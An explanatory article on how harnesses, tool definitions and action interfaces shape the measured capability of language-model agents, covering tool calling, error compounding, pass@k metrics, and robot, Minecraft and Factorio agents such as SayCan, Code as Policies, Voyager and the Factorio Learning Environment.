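# Tools and action interfaces for language-model agents, and how they change measured capability

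## How a language model is given actions in an environment

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file, press a button or move a robot's arm on its own. A language-model agent pairs the model with ordinary software, called a harness, that can take such actions. The harness describes the situation to the model, carries out the action named in the model's reply, and includes the result in the next prompt. Coding assistants, web-browsing agents, game-playing programs and some robots work this way.

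As the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of an agent runs the model and the harness together. The score therefore reflects both, which makes it harder to measure what the model can do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one of 50 tasks (2%) on the benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile in one coding harness and six (12%) in another. The exact ratio means little because so few tasks were solved and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal.

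### From text to action

Take an invented case: a language model directs a robot in a warehouse. The programmer first describes each available action, or tool, by giving it a name, a description and a list of arguments with their types. In the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out, a tool for driving looks roughly like this:

```
{"name": "drive",
 "description": "Drive straight ahead. Stops at obstacles.",
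 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"metres": {"type": "number"}},
                "required": ["metres"]}}
```

OpenAI's service inserts tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax its models were trained on. Each definition therefore uses up part of the context window, the limited amount of text (counted in word fragments called tokens) that a model can process at once. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than about 20 tools. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, lets a harness fetch definitions from outside programs.

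To drive, the model produces a tool call, which is a piece of structured text naming a tool and its arguments:

```
{"name": "drive", "arguments": {"metres": 14}}
```

The robot has not moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own". *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) makes the same point about coding, where a proposed file change is only part of the model's response until the harness accepts the call. The orchestrator, the part of the harness that runs the loop, reads the call, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the definition, and then runs the function. This check catches the word "fourteen" where a number belongs, but not a mistaken number such as 140 metres.

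The orchestrator appends the result, such as `{"status": "ok", "moved": 14.0}`, to the conversation and sends the model the whole conversation, including the original request and the earlier calls with their results. The model responds with another call or a final reply, and the loop repeats until a reply contains no call. The loop can also end because the model refuses or reaches its token limit, so the orchestrator needs code to handle those cases too.

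*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this cycle its usual form. At step t, the model has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t), the observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action from a set A. Yao and colleagues enlarged A to include L, the set of all strings of ordinary language. A string from L, called a "thought", doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the context and influences later steps. Their Wikipedia interface had three actions: search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. They taught the format to PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

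Language models now acquire much of their ability to use tools through training. Anthropic reports that Claude calls the company's published shell and file-editing tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because its training included thousands of successful runs with those exact tool definitions. The same model can therefore appear less capable in a harness with unfamiliar tools.

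### What the word "harness" covers

Sources define "scaffold" and "harness" differently. In *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the AI platform Hugging Face defines scaffolding as the instructions, tool descriptions and output format the model works from, and the harness as the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) separates the two by time: scaffolding is assembled before the first prompt, and the harness runs from then on. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source code of eleven agent systems, use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product around it.

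Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines a harness by four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. A harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model perceives and changes its environment; a way to manage what enters and leaves the context window; and at least one control, such as a step limit or a check on the result, that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

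Gertler and colleagues object to any division between scaffold and harness because running systems keep rebuilding their prompts and tool lists, so the two phases don't stay separate. They use "harness" for the whole layer. This sense is better for interpreting test scores, since rewording a tool description can change a score just as a new loop can. In this sense, a harness is all the software that turns a model into an agent: loop, prompts, tools, memory and limits. An evaluation harness is a separate program that gives tasks to a finished agent and grades the results. Some writers use "orchestrator" for a program that coordinates several agents, rather than in the narrower sense above, the part that runs one model's loop.

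A harness can constrain a model, extend it or elicit what it can already do. The simplest way to constrain a model is to leave out a tool. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* recommends this over permission rules, which check each call, because a model without a write tool cannot attempt a write. Extending a model means giving it something it could not get by reasoning over text, such as a sensor reading or the ability to send an email. Eliciting means getting the model to show the most it can do, for instance by giving it clearer instructions or a chance to check its answer. The difference matters when a score goes up, because a gain from elicitation is evidence about the model, whereas a gain from extension may come entirely from the tool. Many tools do some of both, and the score alone is then not enough to separate the two effects.

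### One warehouse job in three layers

The robot stands at packing bench 2 and must fetch a box of M6 bolts. The lowest layer of its harness consists of action wrappers, functions that each expose one operation of the machine. With wrappers alone the job takes 20 calls, shown here in shortened form, five to a line:

```
read_position()  turn(90)       drive(14)        turn(-90)        drive(6)
read_label()     set_lift(1.2)  extend_arm(40)   close_gripper()  retract_arm()
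read_position()  turn(180)      drive(6)         turn(90)         drive(14)
set_lift(0.8)    extend_arm(40) open_gripper()   retract_arm()    read_load()
```

After every one of them the result goes back to the model, which must produce the next. A harness can add a layer of high-level tasks, single calls that its own code carries out as many low-level operations:

```
go_to("aisle 7, bay C")
pick_up("M6 bolts")
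go_to("bench 2")
put_down("bench 2")
```

Each of these stands for one line of the longer list. Some harnesses instead let the model write a short program that combines the wrappers.

Neither version explains where "aisle 7, bay C" came from. That is the business of a state-query service, which records what the harness has learned about the environment and answers questions about it:

```
find_item("M6 bolts")
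→ {"aisle": 7, "bay": "C", "height_m": 1.2, "last_seen": "09:42"}
```

Without such a record, the model has to search a long transcript of past label readings for the location, or send the robot along the shelves again. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare outside records to a shopping list, which turns a problem of recall into one of recognition without enlarging anyone's memory. They argue that stored procedures do something similar for action, since the model assembles tested pieces instead of improvising every step. A record can also be wrong. If a worker moved the box at ten o'clock, the service will still send the robot to the empty shelf, and only the time stamp would suggest that the location is out of date.

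### How errors compound

Assume that every call succeeds 97% of the time, that failures are independent of one another, and that nothing repairs a failure once it has happened. The chance that N calls all succeed is then 0.97 to the power N. For the 20 low-level calls this comes to 54%, and for the four high-level tasks to 89%. (The query adds one call to either version.)

The comparison assumes that a task made of five operations is as reliable as one operation. For `pick_up` to work 97% of the time, each operation inside it has to work about 99.4% of the time. That is plausible if most failures are the model's errors, such as a wrong angle or a forgotten step, because tested code does not skip steps. If the failures come from a gripper that slips, bundling the operations doesn't help. Five operations that each work 97% of the time make a task that works 86% of the time, and four such tasks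 in a row succeed 54% of the time, the same as without bundling.

Measured gains can be much smaller than 35 points. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models on 81 simulated jobs, offering the same functions at four levels of bundling. Average completion was 42% with eight to ten single-purpose tools, 49% with four task-level tools, 42% with two broad tools and 36% with a single catch-all tool. Putting a smart home into its night routine took eight calls with single-purpose tools and three with task-level ones. With the catch-all tool it still took five, and the model had to specify in the arguments what a tool's name would otherwise indicate. In 28% of runs with the catch-all tool, the model called no tool at all. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier systems.

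The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step in a software task was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If the chance of error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of steps in a long run would be wrong. With independent errors at that average rate, 37% of 20-step runs would be free of error. With the two measured rates, the share would be 54%, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that part of this clustering may come from the tasks, since a hard task makes both the first error and the next one more likely.

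*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on chains of up to 20 linked web-service jobs. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single jobs, so the formula predicts that it would pass 35% of 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from grading, because a chain's grade depends only on the last job and the earlier jobs it relies on. The rest probably reflects uneven competence, since a model that handles the early jobs in a simulated world tends to handle the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding as a null model for comparison, not a confirmed law, and describes long runs as tending to end either well or badly derailed. Recovery would also help, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that agents rarely notice their first mistake.

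High-level tasks make a model less flexible. Suppose a pallet blocks the box of bolts and `pick_up` returns a failure. If nobody wrote a task for moving pallets, the job ends there, whereas a model with access to the wrappers could at least try to nudge the pallet aside. The web agents in *WALT* (2025) had this problem. Calls to their composite tools almost never failed, yet an agent asked to find the most expensive boat pictured on water and give it five stars could not reliably carry out the rating. Those agents kept the primitive clicks alongside the composite tools and used both heavily. When tasks are built on other tasks, an error in one can also crash those that depend on it. In *SkillCraft* (2026), a low-level routine returned empty fields for an unusual dog breed, which crashed the routine above it and then the one above that. *CIPO* (2026) treats the choice between a single operation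 and a bundled one as a decision that the model should learn to make at each step.

### Baselines and repeated attempts

To measure what a harness adds, a tester must compare it with "bare model access", which can mean either that the model has no tools and answers a single prompt, or that it has one general tool in a simple loop. An example of the second is mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool runs shell commands. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores come from different models at different dates. This setup is hardly bare, because a shell gives the model access to nearly everything on the computer.

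The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Yao and colleagues' model scored 27.4% on the question-answering test HotpotQA when it combined thoughts with Wikipedia actions. That was higher than its score with actions alone (25.7%) but lower than its score when it reasoned without tools (29.4%). On the fact-checking test Fever, the combined version beat both. A third common design gives every model the same tools and loop, as *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does to attribute differences to the models. This design suits comparisons between models but does not show what the tools contributed.

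Scores also depend on how a tester counts repeated attempts. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced, is the chance that all k do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability 0.8 therefore has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%.

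Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, which brings pass@3 and pass^3 closer together. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, the model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. If every task were equally hard for it, pass@3 would be 98% and pass^3 would be 40%. The measured values were 87.6% and 58.8%, as expected if the model nearly always passes some tasks and hardly ever passes others.

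Which figure to quote depends on the consequences of failure. Across the 19 models that Wan and colleagues ran, pass@5 (the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts) was between 85% and 92%, while pass^5 (the share solved in all five) ranged from 42% to 86%. A harness that can check its results and restart from a clean state gets close to the pass@5 figures, and weak models then look much like strong ones. A robot that has dropped a box of bolts can't restart from a clean state, so pass^5 is the more relevant figure for it.

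## Robots: choosing among skills and writing control code

In 2022, robotics researchers at Google built two systems that let a language model direct a robot. In SayCan, the model chooses one trained skill at a time from a fixed list. In Code as Policies, the model writes a program that makes such choices while running. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places the two systems at opposite ends of a spectrum of ways to connect a model to a robot.

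### SayCan: choosing from a menu

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest that a robot use a vacuum cleaner it doesn't have. To rule out such answers, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, restricted the model to the skills of a one-armed kitchen robot on wheels, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. Each skill is a trained behaviour in which a neural network turns camera images into movements, so each choice the model makes starts a high-level task. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills and tested the system with those that combined well and already worked best.

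The model does not write a tool call. For each skill π, the harness computes how probable the model finds the skill's description ℓ_π as the next step for the instruction i. This probability, p(ℓ_π | i), stands for the skill's usefulness. A separate network, the value function, looks at the current state s and estimates p(c_π | s, ℓ_π), the chance that the robot would complete the skill if it started now. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, which is why its output can serve as a probability. The harness selects the skill with the highest product:

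π* = argmax_π p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i)

If a failed skill contributes nothing, the product is proportional to the chance that the skill makes progress on the instruction. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, and the harness adds that skill's description to the plan and scores the options again. This repeats until the option "done" scores highest.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, three of the skills might score as follows:

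| Skill | Usefulness (language model) | Chance of success (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |

The model scores picking up the sponge highest, but the robot can't pick up a sponge it can't see, so it looks for one first. When a sponge comes into view, the value for picking it up rises, and the robot can select that skill at the next step.

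Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, with PaLM-540B as the language model. Human raters judged the chosen skills correct for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. Without the value function, the chosen skills were correct for 67%, or 17 fewer instructions. Five of those 17 came from a group of only 11 that tested whether the system took account of the current state, for example when the job was already half done. In that group, the value function raised the share with correct skills from 18% to 64%.

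The gain looks smaller against a better baseline. When the model wrote its plan freely and the harness matched each step to the skill with the most similar description, 74% of plans were correct, compared with 84% for the full system. The choice of language model mattered about as much as the value function. Using a smaller model, FLAN, with the same skills lowered the share of correct plans to 70%.

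### Code as Policies: writing the program

SayCan can move a can "a bit to the right" only if someone has trained a skill for it. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, instead had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, write short Python programs. These call perception functions, which answer state queries such as where the red block is, and movement primitives, which are action wrappers. The prompt names the available functions and shows a few instructions with matching code. An invented program for "line up the loose blocks" could look like this:

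```
x = 0.10
for block in find_objects("block"):
    if not is_inside(block, "bowl"):
        put_at(block, x, 0.30)
        x = x + 0.10
```

The loop handles any number of blocks, the condition skips those already in a bowl, and the arithmetic produces positions that no menu lists. A program can also react to what happens. For example, a `while` loop can keep nudging a block until the camera shows it in the right place, without another call to the model.

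The model may also call functions that don't exist yet. If `is_inside` is undefined, for example, the harness prompts the model to write it, then checks the new code for other undefined functions. On 37 robot-programming problems, this procedure raised the pass rate of the largest Codex model from 81% to 95%. The harness can save the new functions for later programs, and agents in Minecraft have since built skill libraries this way.

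Liang and colleagues compared their code-writing system with a planner that chose its steps in plain language. On multi-step jobs at a simulated table, the code-writing system succeeded in 97% of trials and the planner in 86%. The rates fell to 80% and 64% with instructions and objects that the prompt's examples did not cover. The code-writing system also completed 62% of unfamiliar jobs that need exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, which the planner could not attempt. Liang and colleagues showed successful runs on real robots but did not measure success rates for them.

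The same freedom allows new errors. SayCan's model can choose the wrong skill but cannot select one that doesn't exist. The program above doesn't check the length of the table, so with enough blocks the robot will put the last ones over the edge. A `while` loop never ends if the reading it waits for never comes. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prints a program that a small model wrote to stack a red cube on a green one. The program is valid Python, but it moves the empty gripper above the green cube and opens it without ever picking up the red one. Liang and colleagues' harness rejected programs that imported other code or tried to execute text as code, but they had no way to tell in advance whether a program would do the task.

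### Taking the hand-made functions away

Much early work of this kind gave the model convenient functions, such as one that stacks a list of objects in order. Fu and colleagues set out to measure how much of the success came from these. They tested 12 models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks that ranged from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. Each model had 100 trials per task at each of four levels:

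| Level | Functions | Knowledge of the scene | Usage examples for low-level functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | Not needed |
| S2 | High-level | From camera images | Not needed |
| S3 | Low-level | From camera images | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | From camera images | No |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. At S4, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of programs that seven of the paper's authors had written with the same functions. The comparison favours the humans, who could debug their scripts beforehand while the models had a single try.

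Feedback made up for much of the loss. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than with high-level ones when it could revise its program over several turns and a second model described in words how the scene had changed. Raw camera images lowered success, across the models that accept them, compared with the program's text output alone. Fu and colleagues then built an agent that combined the written descriptions with several parallel drafts and nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. Using only low-level functions, it equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. On LIBERO-PRO, which rearranges familiar tabletop scenes or changes the instruction, its average success rates were only 12% to 26%.

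Another harness, ASPIRE, did much better on LIBERO-PRO. It records camera images before and after each call, reruns proposed repairs and stores those that work. According to Li and colleagues, these features together raised average success from 14% to 62%. They also say low scores can be misleading. In an analysis of failed runs by another system, OpenRUA, about a quarter involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a check that contradicted the instruction.

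### Whether stronger models need less help

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on five simulated tasks, including plugging in a USB-C connector and hanging up a tool. Each model received 30 general skills, stored as code with written instructions, and expert-written skills for each task. Each model wrote a program and revised it twice after seeing the results. Human-written programs succeeded 82% of the time.

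| Model | First program | After two revisions | New code in first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (highest effort) | 45% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% | 4–7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 46% | 4–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 4–7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38% | 44% | 4–7% |

The models that wrote more of their own code improved more. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models are limited to the expert skills, while stronger models build on them. Seven models is a small sample for that conclusion, and GPT-6 Astra, which is in the lower group, is the strongest of eight agents in another robot test. The scores are also noisy. Opus 5 scored 81% at a lower effort setting, which is higher than its score at the highest setting.

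Even strong models struggled without the expert skills. One task was to pass a 150 mm syringe through a 55 mm opening. In 17 of 19 first attempts, the model's program carried the syringe flat over the opening or released it there. The human program treated the syringe as part of the moving arm and planned a path around obstacles. None of the models wrote code that did this, though after feedback they often found workarounds, such as turning the syringe upright above the lid.

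How the harness described the scene also made a large difference. Opus 5's overall success rate was 30% when positions were given in room coordinates and 40% when they were given relative to the objects. Adding labels for important parts, such as the ring of a wrench, raised it to 52%. The model could have worked out the relative positions from the room coordinates, but it often failed to do so.

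*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let eight agents choose how to control simulated robots on 456 hard tasks, and varied their access to the simulator. GPT-6 Astra, the top agent, solved 34% with only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no restarts. On the 391 tasks that also had a privileged version, it solved 30% under those conditions and 77% with full simulator state and unlimited restarts. The restarts helped it more than exact object positions did. The two weakest agents solved fewer than 10% of the tasks even with these privileges, so a model needs some ability before it can use the extra help. Switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by up to 12 points.

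Stronger models therefore seem to depend less on ready-made code, but they still benefit greatly from exact information and repeated attempts. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) supports the first claim, citing Fu and colleagues' results as evidence that high-level interfaces help small models most.

Scores from different interfaces are hard to compare. On LIBERO, the set of tabletop tasks from which LIBERO-PRO derives, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports 84.9% for an unmodified coding-agent loop with privileged access to the simulator's state. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models steer the gripper one movement at a time from camera images, and the best model completed 5.5% of the LIBERO tasks. The two tests differ in models, control method and access to state. Within Berman and colleagues'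 setup, adding one tool raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The tool let the model move a cursor over the gripper's camera image and look up what was at that point and how far away it was.

### Who does the hard part

A sceptic can object that a high score mostly reflects the people who built the skills, because choosing "pick up the sponge" is much easier than doing it. *SimEX* (2026) makes a similar objection to Code as Policies, whose performance often depends on carefully designed functions that the user must supply. SayCan's results lend the objection some support. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 test instructions correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the trained movements failed when chained together.

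Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on three simple tasks with high-level functions. Its success rate rose from 25% to 80% at lifting a cube and from 30% to 93% at wiping up a spill. The human-written programs reached 93% and 100%. Since such a small model came so close, the functions must account for much of the success, at least on tasks this simple.

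The usual reply is that this division of labour is intended. Ahn and colleagues describe the robot as the model's "hands and eyes", while the model contributes general knowledge about how to do things. In their tests, the skills were not enough by themselves. The robot completed none of the 101 instructions when they passed each full instruction directly to the trained movement network, and 9% when they matched each one to the nearest known command. Berman and colleagues add that a robot in real use would come with pretrained controllers, so testing a model without them understates what it could do in practice.

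A language model can also make a good controller worse. Berman and colleagues paired language models with MolmoAct, a network trained to turn images and instructions into arm movements, and let them accept, adjust or replace each movement it proposed. On 40 standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview reduced performance more than some older models did because it overrode good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, Mythos Preview was the only language model to solve a significant share. Judging a language model by its pair's score on the standard tasks would have credited it with MolmoAct's success.

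Fu and colleagues propose scoring models mainly with low-level functions, so that success depends on the model's own reasoning. *CodeActionBench* (2026) goes further by withholding specialist vision modules, simulator state and ready-made policies in its 25 tasks. Such tests reduce the harness's effect on scores but don't eliminate it. Even Fu and colleagues' lowest level includes software that finds objects in an image and calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. Fu and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, also gave human programmers the same functions, which shows how much is achievable with those tools. If the human programs succeed where a model's programs fail, the tools alone can't explain the failure.

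## Minecraft and Factorio: programming interfaces to a game world

In the video games Minecraft and Factorio, players gather raw materials and turn them into increasingly complex tools or machines. Programs can control the player's character in both games, so a language model can play by writing code, much as it directs a robot in Code as Policies. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, builds up its own library of functions while it plays, whereas the Factorio Learning Environment, released in 2025, gives every model the same functions so that researchers can compare the models.

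### How Voyager builds its library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for controlling a game character. Mineflayer provides functions for steps such as walking to a position or using the item in hand. *Voyager* added a few functions that the paper calls control primitives, though most of them perform high-level tasks. For example, `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)` finds three blocks of stone, walks to them, digs them out and picks them up.

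At the start of each cycle, the harness sends GPT-4 a description of the character's possessions, health, position and surroundings, along with lists of the goals it has reached or missed so far. GPT-4 replies with one goal, which should be new but not too hard, such as mining three logs of wood. In a separate call, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function to reach the goal, and the harness runs it.

The function often fails at first. In one example, it tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The harness returned an error message with the line number, and GPT-4's next version crafted a wooden axe. The control primitives also report obstacles in words, such as that the character needs two more planks to make sticks. In a third call, GPT-4 judges from the character's state whether it has reached the goal, and gives advice if it has not. For example, it takes five pieces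 of raw iron in the inventory as proof that the character has mined five blocks of iron ore. After four failed rounds, the harness requests a different goal.

If the check succeeds, the harness saves the function. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of it, and an embedding model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new goal, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion, which the harness converts into another vector along with the latest feedback. The harness then adds the five saved functions with the closest vectors to the prompt for writing code. In 309 test searches, the relevant function was in the top five 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

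New functions can call saved ones. In simplified form, a function for smelting iron might look like this:

```
async function smeltIron(bot) {
  if (!hasItem(bot, "furnace")) await craftFurnace(bot);
  await placeItem(bot, "furnace", freeSpotNear(bot));
  await smeltItem(bot, "raw_iron", "coal", 5);
}
```

Here `craftFurnace` is a function that Voyager wrote and saved earlier, while `placeItem` and `smeltItem` are control primitives. Wang and colleagues call each saved function a skill, though some newer products use that word for packages of written instructions. GPT-4 does not change during play, so everything Voyager learns is stored in this library of skills and in the record of past goals.

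### Which parts of Voyager mattered

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general-purpose agent designs that they adapted to Minecraft: ReAct, Reflexion (which adds reflection on past mistakes) and AutoGPT (which splits a goal into smaller ones). Each agent had three runs of 160 prompting rounds. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. The table shows the average number of rounds each design needed to make its first tool of each material.

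| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

The library explains little of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT here, because Voyager was nearly as fast without it. The library helped later in the runs, when the version without it stopped finding many new items. The diamond result is weak evidence either way because it comes from a single run. The comparison also favoured Voyager in some respects, since the other agents had only the instruction to explore and get as many items as possible, and ReAct did not receive the interpreter's error messages.

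A second test placed the character in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking about 19 rounds on average. Without its library of saved code, it succeeded in 11 but needed about 30 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced other parts and counted the items found:

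| Change | Effect on the number of different items |
|---|---|
| Random goals instead of GPT-4's | 93% fewer |
| No check of success | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for writing code | About 82% fewer (GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many) |

Removing the game's messages or the interpreter's errors also reduced the count, but by less than removing the check did. These losses add up to far more than 100% because the parts depend on one another, so they can't be used to split the score between the model and the harness. Even the third row understates the model's contribution, since GPT-4 still chose the goals and checked the results.

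The random goals are a weak baseline. The harness drew them from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so it could set a diamond sword as the goal before the character had a pickaxe. Wang and colleagues also tried a handwritten list of ten goals, which did worse than GPT-4's choices. But that list led step by step to a diamond, so it was poorly suited to finding many different items. A human expert's list designed for variety might have done much better.

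An agent can also start with a ready-made library. *Odyssey* (2024) tested such a library in Minecraft and obtained a diamond in 21.7% of attempts within five minutes and in 92.5% within ten. With this library, an agent based on a small model trained for Minecraft could outperform Voyager on planning tasks. That result is partly due to the people who prepared the library, as with SayCan's trained skills.

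### Playing from text instead of pixels

Voyager receives no images of the screen, because the version of GPT-4 available to its developers accepted only text. The harness instead lists the kinds of blocks and creatures within 32 blocks of the character, which gives Voyager information that a human player lacks. `mineBlock` searches the surrounding blocks by name without checking whether they are visible, so it can find iron ore inside solid rock, where a person would have to dig. The 32-block limit on this search is set by an instruction in the prompt, which adds "Do not cheat", so it depends on GPT-4 following the instruction.

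The game is also easier because the character keeps its possessions when it dies and the harness measures progress in rounds of prompting instead of playing time. For these reasons, Voyager's results do not show how it compares with a human player. Wang and colleagues also declined to compare it with earlier agents that worked from pixels and used low-level controls, because Mineflayer handles the vision and movement problems that those agents had to solve.

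Because Voyager plays from text, it cannot see whether a wall is straight, so its prompt rules out goals that involve building, placing or planting. It did build a house and a portal when people looked at the screen and told it what to correct. A follow-up project, *VoyagerVision* (2025), adds visual input. The success check can also misread the text it receives. It sometimes did not count spider string, an item that spiders drop, as evidence that the character had killed a spider.

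### The Factorio Learning Environment

In Factorio, the player mines ore, smelts it into metal and connects machines with conveyor belts until the factory can produce a rocket. A single misplaced machine can stop the whole factory. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) gave models 23 Python functions for playing the game. Ten observe the game, for example by finding the nearest ore, and 13 act on it, for example by placing a machine. Most are simple, but `connect_entities` finds a route between two machines and lays the belts, pipes or power lines along it.

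The model's programs run in a Python interpreter that stays open, so a variable from one program is still available in the next. The model learns about the game from what its programs print and from error messages. An invented first program for mining iron could look like this:

```
ore = nearest(Resource.IronOre)
move_to(ore)
drill = place_entity(Prototype.BurnerMiningDrill,
                     position=ore, direction=Direction.DOWN)
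chest = place_entity(Prototype.WoodenChest,
                     position=drill.drop_position)
sleep(5)
drill = get_entity(Prototype.BurnerMiningDrill, drill.position)
assert drill.status == EntityStatus.WORKING, drill.status
```

The first line asks for the position of some ore. The program then places a drill there, with a chest where the drill drops what it digs up. `place_entity` returns a snapshot of the drill that doesn't update, so the program queries the drill again after five seconds. The last line stops with an error if the drill isn't working. In this case the error gives the status as "no fuel", because this kind of drill burns coal and the program never supplied any. The drill and the chest are still in place, so the next program only has to add the coal:

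```
insert_item(Prototype.Coal, drill, quantity=5)
sleep(5)
print(get_entity(Prototype.BurnerMiningDrill, drill.position).status)
```

Real repairs are harder. The Factorio Learning Environment team's notes on version 0.3 describe a run in which an agent built a factory for iron gears but could not connect the furnaces to the machine that makes the gears. The agent found that two storage chests were blocking the belts and removed them, but a third chest beside the gear machine made the connection fail again. The agent's next program removed that chest too, and the factory reached its target.

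### Scores and typical failures

Hopkins and colleagues tested models in two settings. In lab-play, the model gets 24 tasks, each of which is to build a factory that produces a certain item at a set rate, such as 16 iron plates a minute. The easiest task needs at most two machines and the hardest close to 100. The character starts with all the necessary equipment, and the model has 128 steps, each of which runs one program. The final published version has 33 lab-play tasks. In open play, the model starts on a new map and is told to build the largest possible factory in 5,000 steps.

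The table shows the share of successful lab-play runs in the original test, along with later results from *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025), the Factorio Learning Environment's notes on version 0.2.

| Model | Successful lab-play runs |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (added in version 0.2) | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with backtracking (added in version 0.2) | 28.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (added in version 0.2) | 18.4% |
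| GPT-4o | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% |

In open play, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's factories produced goods with a median value of 293,206 points, over five times Llama 3.3 70B's 54,998. But Claude reached only 28 milestones, such as making a new kind of item, compared with Llama's 26. Claude was the only model that consistently researched new technology. This research gave it electric drills after about 3,000 steps, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000.

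Many failures were spatial errors, such as placing machines on top of each other, leaving no room for belts, or misplacing the mechanical arms that load and unload machines. When a factory did not work, models often checked each machine but not the connections between them, and their repairs sometimes broke working parts. Some models pursued pointless goals in open play. Gemini 2 Flash, for example, made over 300 wooden chests by hand.

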